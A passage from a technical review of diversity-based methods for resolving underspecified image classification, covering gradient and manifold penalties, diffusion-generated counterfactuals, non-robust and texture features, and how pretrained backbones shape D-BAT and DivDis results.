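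Fine-tuning then raised the average to 84.8%, and three rounds of distillation raised it to 85.4%, almost the reference limit. The larger set had no such step, and might not have gained as much from one, because 128 models would have had only two pixels each.

The gradient maps also changed, with each model responding to a connected region instead of isolated pixels. The networks were fully connected and had no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, so the preference came from the images. Neighbouring pixels vary together, so the projection spreads a gradient on one pixel over the pixels around it. In the collages, tiles also have fixed borders and their contents can vary independently, which makes a tile a more natural unit for the method to find than a bird among reeds, which has no fixed border.

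### Twenty-four directions

A manifold with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions at any point, so at most $d$ models can satisfy both penalties perfectly. The gradient of any further model would have to overlap with another model's gradient or point off the manifold. From the distances between neighbouring images, Teney and colleagues estimated that the collages have about 23.8 dimensions. Training between 4 and 24 models worked well, and accuracy fell with more than 24.

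This agreement between theory and experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. The PCA had 24 components and the autoencoder compressed each image to 24 numbers, so neither projection could provide more than 24 independent directions, whatever the true dimension of the data. To confirm the estimate, someone would have to vary the number of dimensions in the projections and check whether the breakdown stayed at 24.

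The collages also contain only four concepts. If 24 models each use one of the four tiles, an average of six share each tile, perhaps with one using the left side of a zero and another the right side. Teney and colleagues found that larger sets learned finer-grained features. These differences can affect predictions on natural images, so they are not empty, unlike single-pixel differences. But few people would want a label to mean "the left side of the digit looks like a zero". The number of models that train successfully is therefore higher than the number of interpretations of the labels worth considering.

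### Tissue images and questions about photographs

For Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained 12 linear classifiers on its 1,024 features. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same for every image. The table gives the 2022 accuracy of the best classifier at the test hospital.

| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary | 68.4% |
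| Independence penalty | 74.6% |
| Independence and hard projection, autoencoder | 76.3% |
| Independence and soft penalty, PCA | 79.0% |
| Independence and soft penalty, autoencoder | 80.3% |
| Independence and hard projection, PCA | 81.6% |
| The same with fine-tuning and distillation | 82.5% |

The table shows results for the first of ten pretrained networks, which benefited more from the hard PCA projection than any other. Across all ten, the independence penalty combined with hard PCA projection raised the best accuracy by 0.1 to 13.2 percentage points, with an average of 6.0. The penalty alone changed it by −1.5 to 6.2 points, with an average of 2.6. The projection therefore usually helps. Even for the first network, however, the final accuracy is below NoisyStudent's 86.7%.

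Part of the gain comes from oracle selection, because the reported figure is the best of 12 classifiers whose accuracies varied widely, both above and below the ordinary accuracy. Labelled images from the validation hospital would not reliably have identified the best classifier for the new hospital, because the best classifiers for the two hospitals were typically different. In a few repeated experiments, accuracy on 1% of the test images (fewer than 1,000) had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. A modest number of labels from the new hospital would therefore be enough to choose a classifier, but a user would have to obtain them.

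The third test used the yes-or-no questions from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. On questions with unusual answers, the best of three ordinarily trained models was 66.5% accurate. The best accuracy rose to 67.1% with the independence penalty and to 72.5% with both penalties. The average rank correlation between the models' heat maps, which show the image regions they relied on, was 0.68 with ordinary training, 0.57 with the independence penalty and 0.59 with both penalties. The independence penalty alone was therefore enough to make the models rely on more different regions, but accuracy improved much more when the manifold penalty was added.

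The gain disappeared on the full set of GQA questions. Accuracy on unusual answers was 35.6% with ordinary training and between 33.8% and 35.2% with both penalties, even though the models still relied on different image regions. In one yes-or-no example, three models used different parts of a photograph, and all three wrongly answered that a man was wearing glasses.

### Where the unlabeled images come from

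Learning the manifold requires unlabeled images, unlike using the gradient penalty alone. Teney and colleagues recommend images like those expected at test time. For the collages, they combined the training and test sets, without labels, so the manifold covered every combination of tiles.

Learning the manifold from the training set alone could remove the distinction that the method is supposed to find. Suppose $x_1$ measures how much the animal looks like a waterbird and $x_2$ how much the background looks like water:

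$$x_1 = y + n_1, \qquad x_2 = y + n_2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, equally often, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are unrelated variations, each with a variance of 0.25. PCA finds a variance of 2.25 along the direction $(1,1)$, in which bird and background change together, and 0.25 along $(1,-1)$, in which they change in opposite directions. The first direction accounts for 90% of the total variance, so a PCA that keeps 85%, the proportion used for the collages, would drop the second. The bird classifier and the background classifier would then have the same projected gradient, like the two redundant pixels.

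If we add an equal number of images in which bird and background are unrelated, the variances become 1.75 and 0.75. The first direction then accounts for only 70% of the total, so PCA keeps both directions. The projection leaves the two classifiers' gradients unchanged, and the classifiers count as fully independent. The unlabeled images therefore determine whether the difference between bird and background belongs to the manifold.

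### High variance and natural nuisances

Even with suitable images, PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, not by whether they matter. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to output one easy and one hard feature of its input perfectly. The easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5%. Plots of the first few principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little sign of the hard one.

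Adding easy features makes this worse. In experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), each extra easy feature moved the hard one to a later principal component, so a method that keeps a fixed number of components could discard it. This risk matters most when PCA runs on a network's learned features, as it did for Camelyon17. Diversity methods look for concepts that networks would ignore because of simplicity bias, and these are the ones likely to have low variance.

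A gentler approach weights the directions without removing any. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, push gradients apart most strongly along high-variance directions. Compared with treating all pixel directions equally, this weighting raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and lowered it from 96.3% to 96.1% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it gained 2.0 points on corrupted images and lost 0.7 on clean ones. Low-variance directions seem to carry a little useful information along with much that is fragile. But better accuracy on corrupted images doesn't show that the ensemble members learned different concepts.

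Some high-variance directions are nuisances, and these are harder to exclude because they occur in real images. Let $x_1$ measure whether cells look cancerous, with a value of 2 for tumours and −2 for normal tissue, and let $x_2$ be the strength of the stain, which varies between −1 and 1 in the training data. Consider the classifiers

$$f = x_1 + x_2, \qquad g = x_1 - x_2$$

Their gradients, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, are orthogonal. Both inputs vary naturally, so the on-manifold penalty is zero for both classifiers. Both also label every training slide correctly, because the stain never outweighs the cells there. At a new hospital where the stain strength is 3, $f$ labels every slide a tumour and $g$ labels every slide normal, although neither has learned a second meaning of "tumour".

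This kind of solution could contribute to the Camelyon17 results. If the ordinary classifier relied slightly on staining, a classifier that weighted staining in the opposite direction might do better at the test hospital and worse at another, and oracle selection would pick it. That would fit the finding that different classifiers did best at the two hospitals, though it is not the only explanation.

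Such nuisances are prominent in recent pathology models. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models pretrained on large collections of tissue images. For each of 2,000 image patches, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar features, then divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same medical centre. Only one model scored above 1, at 1.2. Given the features of another model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier could identify the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

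Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) also found distinct hospital signatures in such features in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) describes the problem as ongoing and attributes it to differences in how institutions fix, process, stain and scan tissue. A manifold learned from these features would probably include differences between hospitals among its main directions.

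### Disagreement on generated images

Gradient methods also have difficulty when two features occupy the same part of an image, such as the colour and shape of one object. Comparing predictions avoids this, but requires unlabeled images in which the features don't always match. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues proposed generating those images. They developed the idea into a method, DiffDiv, in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023).

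DiffDiv uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then create new images from pure noise. The diffusion model trains on the same images as the classifiers, in which all the features match. The classifiers fit the labels on the real images and disagree only on the generated ones.

The generated images have to look natural but also break the correlation, which a perfect copy of the training distribution would preserve. Scimeca and colleagues therefore stop training the diffusion model early. At first the model produces many new combinations of features, but the images are unrealistic. After long training the images are accurate, but few combinations are new. In between, it generates recognisable objects in combinations absent from the training set, such as a heart in a colour that had always appeared with another shape.

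Each experiment trained 100 networks with 3,000 generated images and tried five measures of disagreement. Without a diversity objective, every network relied on the easiest cue. The table gives the share of networks that relied on a different cue. The first two numeric columns use the most successful measure in each case, and the last uses the measure adapted from DivDis.

| Images and easiest cue | Real images with mismatched features | Generated images | Generated images, DivDis measure |
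|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coloured shapes: colour | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| Faces: ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 2% |
| Celebrity portraits: pale skin | 14% | 9% | 0% |

Most networks kept using the shortcut, even with real images. The criterion for switching was also generous, since a network counted as using whichever cue gave it the highest test accuracy, even if that accuracy was low. Across the five measures, accuracy on the alternative cues rose by an average of only 0.5 to 8.2 percentage points.

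Networks also became worse at the original task. With the measure that moved the most networks on the celebrity portraits, average accuracy on images like the training set fell from 85.7% to 65.0%. In the earlier paper by Scimeca and colleagues, one measure moved 46% of the networks away from ethnicity, but their average accuracy fell from 93.1% to 58.8%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Many of those networks no longer fitted the labels, so they had not learned a different rule that explained the labels.

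A generator can also leave marks on its images. A network could learn to recognise the distortions of an unfinished diffusion model and reverse its answer whenever they appear, like the flip rule for D-BAT. This is consistent with one comparison, in which the measured diversity of predictions with generated images was almost always within 5% of the level reached with real mismatched images, but fewer networks changed their cue. Scimeca and colleagues did not test for dataset recognition directly. They also used real images with mismatched features to choose the weight on disagreement, so their experiments still depended on some of the data that the method is meant to replace.

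Newer work also creates images for classifiers to disagree on without using a generative model. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), each training image has a 30% chance of being blurred. Several heads learn the correct labels on the clear images and learn to make different predictions on the blurred ones. Blurring a waterbird on a lake doesn't put it on land, so it gives the heads no reason to separate bird from background. This doesn't matter for the paper's goal of detecting unfamiliar satellite and aerial images, which only requires the heads to disagree when an image looks unusual.

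Two papers from 2025 use generated images to correct a classifier instead of training a diverse set of classifiers. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) make small changes to images that reverse a classifier's decision while keeping the images plausible. They then train a new classifier on the changed images, labelled with the reversed decisions. The new classifier was accurate on the original images and relied much less on spurious correlations. Staying near the manifold seems to help in this setting too.

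*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) pairs a generator that makes plausible changes to images with a teacher that judges which changes should affect the label and decides which images to keep. The teacher can be a person who compares each image with its original, or a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Another version uses a map of where the relevant features are, and keeps or discards an image according to where it changed. The researchers also tested a teacher that chose at random, to check that any improvement came from the feedback and not just from the extra images.

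## Adversarial and texture features that do predict the label

Unlike the changes that the manifold penalty targets, some features vary in natural images and predict the label, but people either can't see them or wouldn't base the label on them. A hypothesis that uses such a feature can be accurate on new photographs, so it is harder to dismiss than one that depends on a single pixel.

### Robust and non-robust features

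An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for anyone to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced many of these errors to real patterns in the data. Earlier explanations had mostly treated them as statistical accidents or as a side effect of high-dimensional inputs.

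They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker makes the most harmful change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

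A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, let $x_1 = y + n_1$ measure the shape of a bird and let $x_2 = 0.02\,(y + n_2)$ measure a faint regularity in its plumage, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent Gaussian variations, each with variance 0.25. The sign of either measurement gives the right label for 97.7% of birds, and after scaling both have a usefulness of 0.89. If an attacker can change each measurement by 0.03, the usefulness of $x_1$ falls to 0.87, while the usefulness of $x_2$ falls to −0.45. The sign of $x_2$ is then right for 16% of birds.

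The definition also includes features we wouldn't normally call patterns in the data. The earlier classifier $x_1 + 10x_3$, where $x_3$ is a pixel that never changes, is useful because of $x_1$ and fragile because of $x_3$. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile part in this way, but their main experiment provides evidence that some fragile features are useful in themselves.

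### Training on images that look mislabelled

The experiment starts with an ordinary trained classifier and a training image, such as a photograph of a dog. The researchers choose another class, such as "cat", and alter the pixels slightly until the classifier labels the image "cat". They store the altered image with that label, although a person would still see a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they train a new network on the altered images and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

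In one version, the new class was random, so an image's visible content was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, the original class determined the new one. For example, every dog might be labeled a horse, and a network that learned from the visible content would classify dogs in the test set as horses. The table gives the 2019 accuracies on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

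| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class set by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10. A small part of the 63.3% may come from visible features, because the alterations can slightly strengthen the visible features of the new class. That can't explain the 43.7%, since the visible features there pointed to the wrong class. The network must have learned patterns in ordinary photographs that people don't see. A fragile combination such as $x_1 + 10x_3$ would not have produced this result, because the attacker would mostly alter $x_3$, which carries no information in the test images.

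The finding has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and again found that networks trained on the altered images classified ordinary ones well above chance. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, applied the random version to five medical datasets. The new networks reached 59.2% on tissue images, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. (These figures average the accuracy for each class.)

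### Disputes over whether the features are real

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposed a stricter test, in which a feature counts as useful only if it also helps networks trained in other ways. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises that line of work as concluding that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only in supervised learning, where a network trains on labels. This weakens the claim that these features are general properties of the objects in the images. But diversity methods train on labels, so their hypotheses can still use these features.

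Crawford and colleagues accept that non-robust features exist but deny that they explain every adversarial example. They compare the attacked network with four others that differ only in their random seeds. If an altered image changes the answers of all five networks, the attack has probably altered a predictive pattern that they share. If it changes only the attacked network's answer, they call it an adversarial bug, meaning a flaw specific to that network's weights.

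When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images, only 4.5% of the standard adversarial examples went back to their correct label, compared with 86% of the "bugs", which were built to fool a single network. Networks trained only on bugs also learn nothing that works on ordinary images. Crawford and colleagues add that the two kinds of example probably lie on a continuum.

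The distinction between bugs and non-robust features matters for diversity methods because bugs don't help predict the label. If two hypotheses differ only in their bugs, the difference is meaningless, whereas two hypotheses that use different non-robust features have each learned something about the classes. A gradient penalty can't distinguish these cases because the models respond to different small input changes in both.

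*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. This explanation may be compatible with the previous one. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, makes the network drop non-robust features partly because they interfere so much with others. Interference alone would not explain why training on images that look mislabelled produces an accurate classifier.

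### Shape against texture

Texture differs from adversarial features because people can see it. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images, each combining one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks had to assign each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

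Their other results show that a network can predict ImageNet labels fairly well from small patches alone or mainly from shape. They tested a network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so cannot use the overall shape of most objects. The correct class was still among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. By the same measure, this network scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs without having trained on any, compared with 92.9% for the normally trained ResNet-50. Its rate of shape choices rose to 81%.

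Newer networks relied more on shape, but a 2021 comparison of 52 of them still found them substantially more texture-biased than people, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023). Researchers continue to use the measure, for example in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), though several recent papers dispute what it shows.

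One problem is that the conflicting texture fills the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed it from the background, and ordinary networks then appeared to gain about as much shape bias as training on stylized images had given them, even though the networks had not changed.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often could not identify the textures. Agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original images, where 0.5 means no preference, but 0.49 on clearer images that showed one cue at a time. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models, which were pretrained on very large image collections, preferred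 shape.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time, rather than making cues conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using 3 by 3 for global shape and 6 by 6 for local shape. To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail while keeping edges. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

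| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Part of the disagreement is over what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues use "texture" only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the outlines of parts as local shape. In both experiments, the older networks depended much more than people on small-scale information. But the recent results undermine the claim that image networks in general prefer texture, and on this test CLIP's profile is close to the human one.

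### Two predictive hypotheses under a diversity objective

Suppose one head recognises ducks by their outline and another by their plumage. Both fit the training labels, but they disagree about a photograph of a wooden decoy. Two heads could also use different non-robust features and disagree about an ordinary duck that lacks one of them. No published work seems to have measured how often an ensemble trained with a diversity objective splits in either way, so its tendency to do so is inferred from the objectives and from related experiments.

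The gradient methods would accept such a pair. In the worked example, the classifiers $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ have orthogonal gradients and incur no on-manifold penalty, provided the learned manifold includes both directions. Their errors are independent given the label, so they disagree on about 4.4% of natural birds.

A PCA that keeps 85% of the variance would drop the faint $x_2$, which contributes well under 0.1% of the total. But a non-robust feature doesn't have to be faint overall, since small changes add up across pixels. Take a pattern that is positive on half of the pixel values and negative on the rest, with equal sizes and a total length of 1. If an attacker may change every value by 4/255, the limit in the medical experiments, an image of $D$ values can move along this pattern by

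$$\sqrt{D} \times \frac{4}{255}$$

This is about 0.25 for a collage of 256 pixels and 6.1 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. At the larger size, natural photographs could differ by several units along the pattern, perhaps enough for PCA to keep it, and an invisible change could still reverse it. PCA keeps texture even more easily, because fur, feathers and bark vary visibly between photographs.

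DivDis and D-BAT would reward these pairs only if the cues predict different labels on the unlabeled images, and some evidence suggests that they do. *Natural Jammers* identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to misleading non-robust features. The 2019 accuracies on CIFAR-10 also imply that the ordinary network and the one trained on randomly relabelled images disagreed on at least 32% of the test photographs, since their accuracies differed by that much. However, a head with 63.3% accuracy would not count as fitting the labels. A diversity objective would therefore more plausibly produce heads that give different weights to robust and non-robust features, rather than a head that uses only non-robust ones.

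*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) provides the closest measurement for shape and texture. It compared networks that received only the edges in an image with a network restricted to small patches. Pairs with one network of each kind had the least correlated predictions, and the best ensemble on STL-10, a small photograph collection, was such a pair. The experiment shows that shape and texture classifiers make different mistakes on natural images. But the researchers built these preferences into the networks, so it doesn't show that an objective rewarding difference would find such classifiers.

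Training both heads to resist small perturbations (adversarial training) would make non-robust features much less useful for lowering the training loss. In the medical experiments, however, it lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It also would not determine whether the heads rely on shape or texture. Kim and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained networks and found no significant change in their relative reliance on the two.

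### The same diversity as a defence

Making an ensemble more secure does not require knowing what its members have learned. Attackers often build an adversarial example on their own copy of a network and use it against someone else's. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) made the members' gradients less aligned so that a single perturbation would fool fewer of them. Their ensembles resisted these transferred attacks better but were somewhat less accurate on unaltered images.

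*DVERGE* (2020) pursued the same aim by training the members to have different non-robust features. It comes close to the missing measurement, but it judged success by whether attacks transferred between members. Attacks can fail to transfer even when the members haven't learned different interpretations of the label.

Later work on these defences also found a limit to comparing gradients. If gradients change quickly around a training image, the angle between them at that image is a poor guide to how the models will respond a short distance away. *LOTOS* (2024) recounts that researchers proposed in 2021 that gradients must change slowly around each image as well as being misaligned, and that a method based on this did better than earlier ones. Smoothness makes the comparison more reliable, but two smooth classifiers can still differ only in which invisible pattern they use.

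### Which predictive features count as meaningful

On one view, human concepts are the standard, because people cannot have intended the labels to express a pattern that nobody perceives. In the medical experiments, heat maps for a network that used non-robust features looked almost like noise, so a doctor could not have used them to choose between hypotheses. Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that interpretable models will need human priors built into their training.

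On the other view, any feature that generalises counts as a real hypothesis. The main argument for this, from Ilyas and colleagues, is that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. Their experiment supports the argument, because the invisible patterns also predicted the labels of new photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) leaves open whether such patterns are real aspects of the world or artifacts. It also describes an experiment in which people shown adversarial images guessed a computer's labels for them more often than chance, so some of these patterns may be less alien than they seem.

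Texture and colour don't separate the two views as sharply, because people recognise both and sometimes want a label to follow them, as in the traffic signs and medical images that Teney and colleagues mention. Burgert and colleagues found that medical networks lost the most accuracy when colour was removed, except on greyscale X-rays, while networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than the others did. Relying on texture is reasonable for a ploughed field, which has no characteristic outline. For a duck, the plumage head and the outline head are better seen as two ways of detecting the same thing, and the difference matters mainly for decoys and drawings.

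Anyone who holds the permissive view also has to specify where a feature must generalise. The table gives Mouton and colleagues' 2026 results on ordinary test images and on versions with changes such as blur, noise and altered contrast.

| Images and training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tissue, all features | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue, mainly robust features | 76.1% | 45.8% |
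| Retinal scans, all features | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, mainly robust features | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Non-robust features seem to help on one set of images and hurt on the other. Pneumonia X-rays were the exception among the five datasets, and the researchers did not test images from other hospitals. They conclude that the right choice depends on where a model will be used.

A pathologist could therefore have good reason to keep a head that relies on a pattern she cannot see, if it is the more accurate one on labelled slides from her own hospital. But she could not conclude from its disagreement with another head that "tumour" has a second meaning, because she could not say what that meaning was.

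## Pretrained features, architecture and head capacity

A hypothesis can use only patterns that its network can compute, and it tends to use the ones the network learns easily. The choice of network could therefore matter more than the diversity objective in determining whether a second hypothesis follows a concept that people recognise.

### Labelings that a linear head can produce

A frozen backbone turns each image into a fixed list of $d$ features, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. A linear head compares a weighted sum of these features with a threshold, so a flat boundary separates the points it classifies as "waterbird" from those it classifies as "landbird".

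With two features, the boundary is a straight line. Suppose four images lie at the corners of a square. There are 16 ways to label them, and a line can produce 14: two in which all corners have the same label, eight in which one corner differs from the rest, and four in which two neighbouring corners differ from the other two. The two it can't produce give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. One of these is the flip rule from the D-BAT example.

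The share of labelings within reach falls quickly as points are added. Let $L(n)$ be the number that a line can produce for $n$ points, no three of which lie on one line. When another point arrives, each old labeling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some line that produces it can pass through the new point. A line turning full circle about the new point sweeps across each old point twice, which gives $2n$ such labelings. Therefore

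$$L(n+1) = L(n) + 2n, \qquad L(n) = n^2 - n + 2$$

| Points | All labelings | Labelings a line can produce | Share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 9% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 382 | 0.04% |

With $d$ features, if no flat boundary passes through more than $d$ of the points, the count becomes

$$2 \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

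A linear head can then produce every labeling of up to $d+1$ points, and exactly half of the labelings of $2(d+1)$ points. The frozen Camelyon17 network described earlier has 1,024 features, so a linear head on it could label 1,025 such images in any way. Requiring the head to be linear therefore does little to restrict the possible labelings when there are few images.

With many images, a linear head on frozen features rules out nearly all possible labelings, but those that remain can still be far too many for a user to examine. DivDis used 1,055,984 labeled and unlabeled images from Camelyon17. On 1,024 frozen features, a linear head could produce roughly $10^{3500}$ of the $10^{318000}$ possible labelings of those images.

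The limit also doesn't favour meaningful labelings over empty ones. Suppose the four images in the earlier Hadamard example lie in order around a square. A line can't produce the second row of the matrix or its negation, but it can produce the other three rows and their negations. If the third row is the correct labeling, a line can still produce the fourth, which gets only half of the images right.

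The limit doesn't exclude nuisances either, since the earlier tumour classifiers that weighted the stain in opposite directions were both linear.

### Frozen backbones and nonlinear heads

The count applies only when the backbone is frozen and the head is linear. A head with a hidden layer can bend its boundary. With two hidden units, it can draw two parallel lines and give one label to points between them and the other label to points outside, which produces both labelings that a single line cannot produce. With enough hidden units, a head can label any number of distinct points in any way.

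Training the backbone has a similar effect even if the heads stay linear, because it moves the points. If one head has to give opposite corners of the square the same label, the backbone can rearrange the points so that a flat boundary separates those two corners from the other two. DivDis trains the backbone beneath its linear heads, and D-BAT trains whole networks, so neither method is protected by the limited number of labelings that a flat boundary can produce on fixed points. Starting from a pretrained network still makes some patterns easier to reach than others.

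Freezing the backbone also doesn't make heads differ. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* argues that heads trained only with cross-entropy on a frozen backbone can end up as nearly the same function, because they receive the same features, labels and loss. If the heads are linear, cross-entropy is a convex function of their weights, so it has no separate local minima where training could settle. With a small penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, and training reaches it from every random start. This would explain why the variation between seeds on Camelyon17 almost disappeared when Teney and colleagues retrained only the final classifier.

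A frozen linear design therefore needs a diversity objective to produce a second hypothesis at all. The features then determine which hypotheses are available.

### Ten networks on two datasets

In 2023, Benoit and colleagues kept the diversity objectives fixed and changed the network. They trained two hypotheses with D-BAT and with DivDis on the altered Waterbirds data and on Office-Home, with photographs as the new distribution.

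They used two architectures. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. Each started from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet. Some of the pretraining was self-supervised, meaning the network learned from the images without their labels.

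The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and average accuracy for Office-Home. The D-BAT columns are for its second network, and the DivDis columns are for its better head. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
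| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ViT, none | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV (self-supervised) | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 (self-supervised) | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% | 43.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (self-supervised) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT, MAE (self-supervised) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
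| ViT, DINO (self-supervised) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, labels and adversarial training | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

With both D-BAT and DivDis, the ResNet-50 pretrained on labels did best on Waterbirds and the ViT pretrained on labels did best on Office-Home. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 beat the second-best network by 10.5 points with D-BAT and 21.1 with DivDis. On Office-Home, the ViT's lead was 17.3 points with D-BAT and 14.8 with DivDis.

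A user couldn't have predicted this from each network's ImageNet accuracy. The ViT pretrained with MAE was the most accurate on ImageNet after fine-tuning but was well behind the best network in all four comparisons. The one pretrained with DINO was third on ImageNet, but DivDis scored only about 10% with it on both datasets.

On Office-Home, the choice of network mattered far more than the diversity objective. Accuracy with ordinary training ranged from 5.1% to 75.9% depending on the network, while D-BAT's second network stayed within 6.1 points of the first. DivDis did worse than ordinary training with seven of the ten networks. Office-Home has no known pair of matching concepts, so we can't tell from these scores whether a small gain came from a second interpretation of the labels.

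The Waterbirds results are clearer because all the networks trained without a diversity objective relied heavily on the background, and none exceeded 35.6% worst-group accuracy. The effect of D-BAT ranged from a loss of 4.9 points with the untrained ViT to a gain of 43.6 points with the same architecture pretrained by MAE. The objective and the data were the same in both cases, so the pretrained weights must have changed what was easiest for the second network to learn.

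Many of the improved scores are still poor evidence of a second concept. A rule that divides each background by irrelevant noise would score around 50% on this test, and only four of the twenty combinations of network and method scored above that. D-BAT's 49.7% with the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is a large gain over 20.9%, but a network could reach that score without recognising birds.

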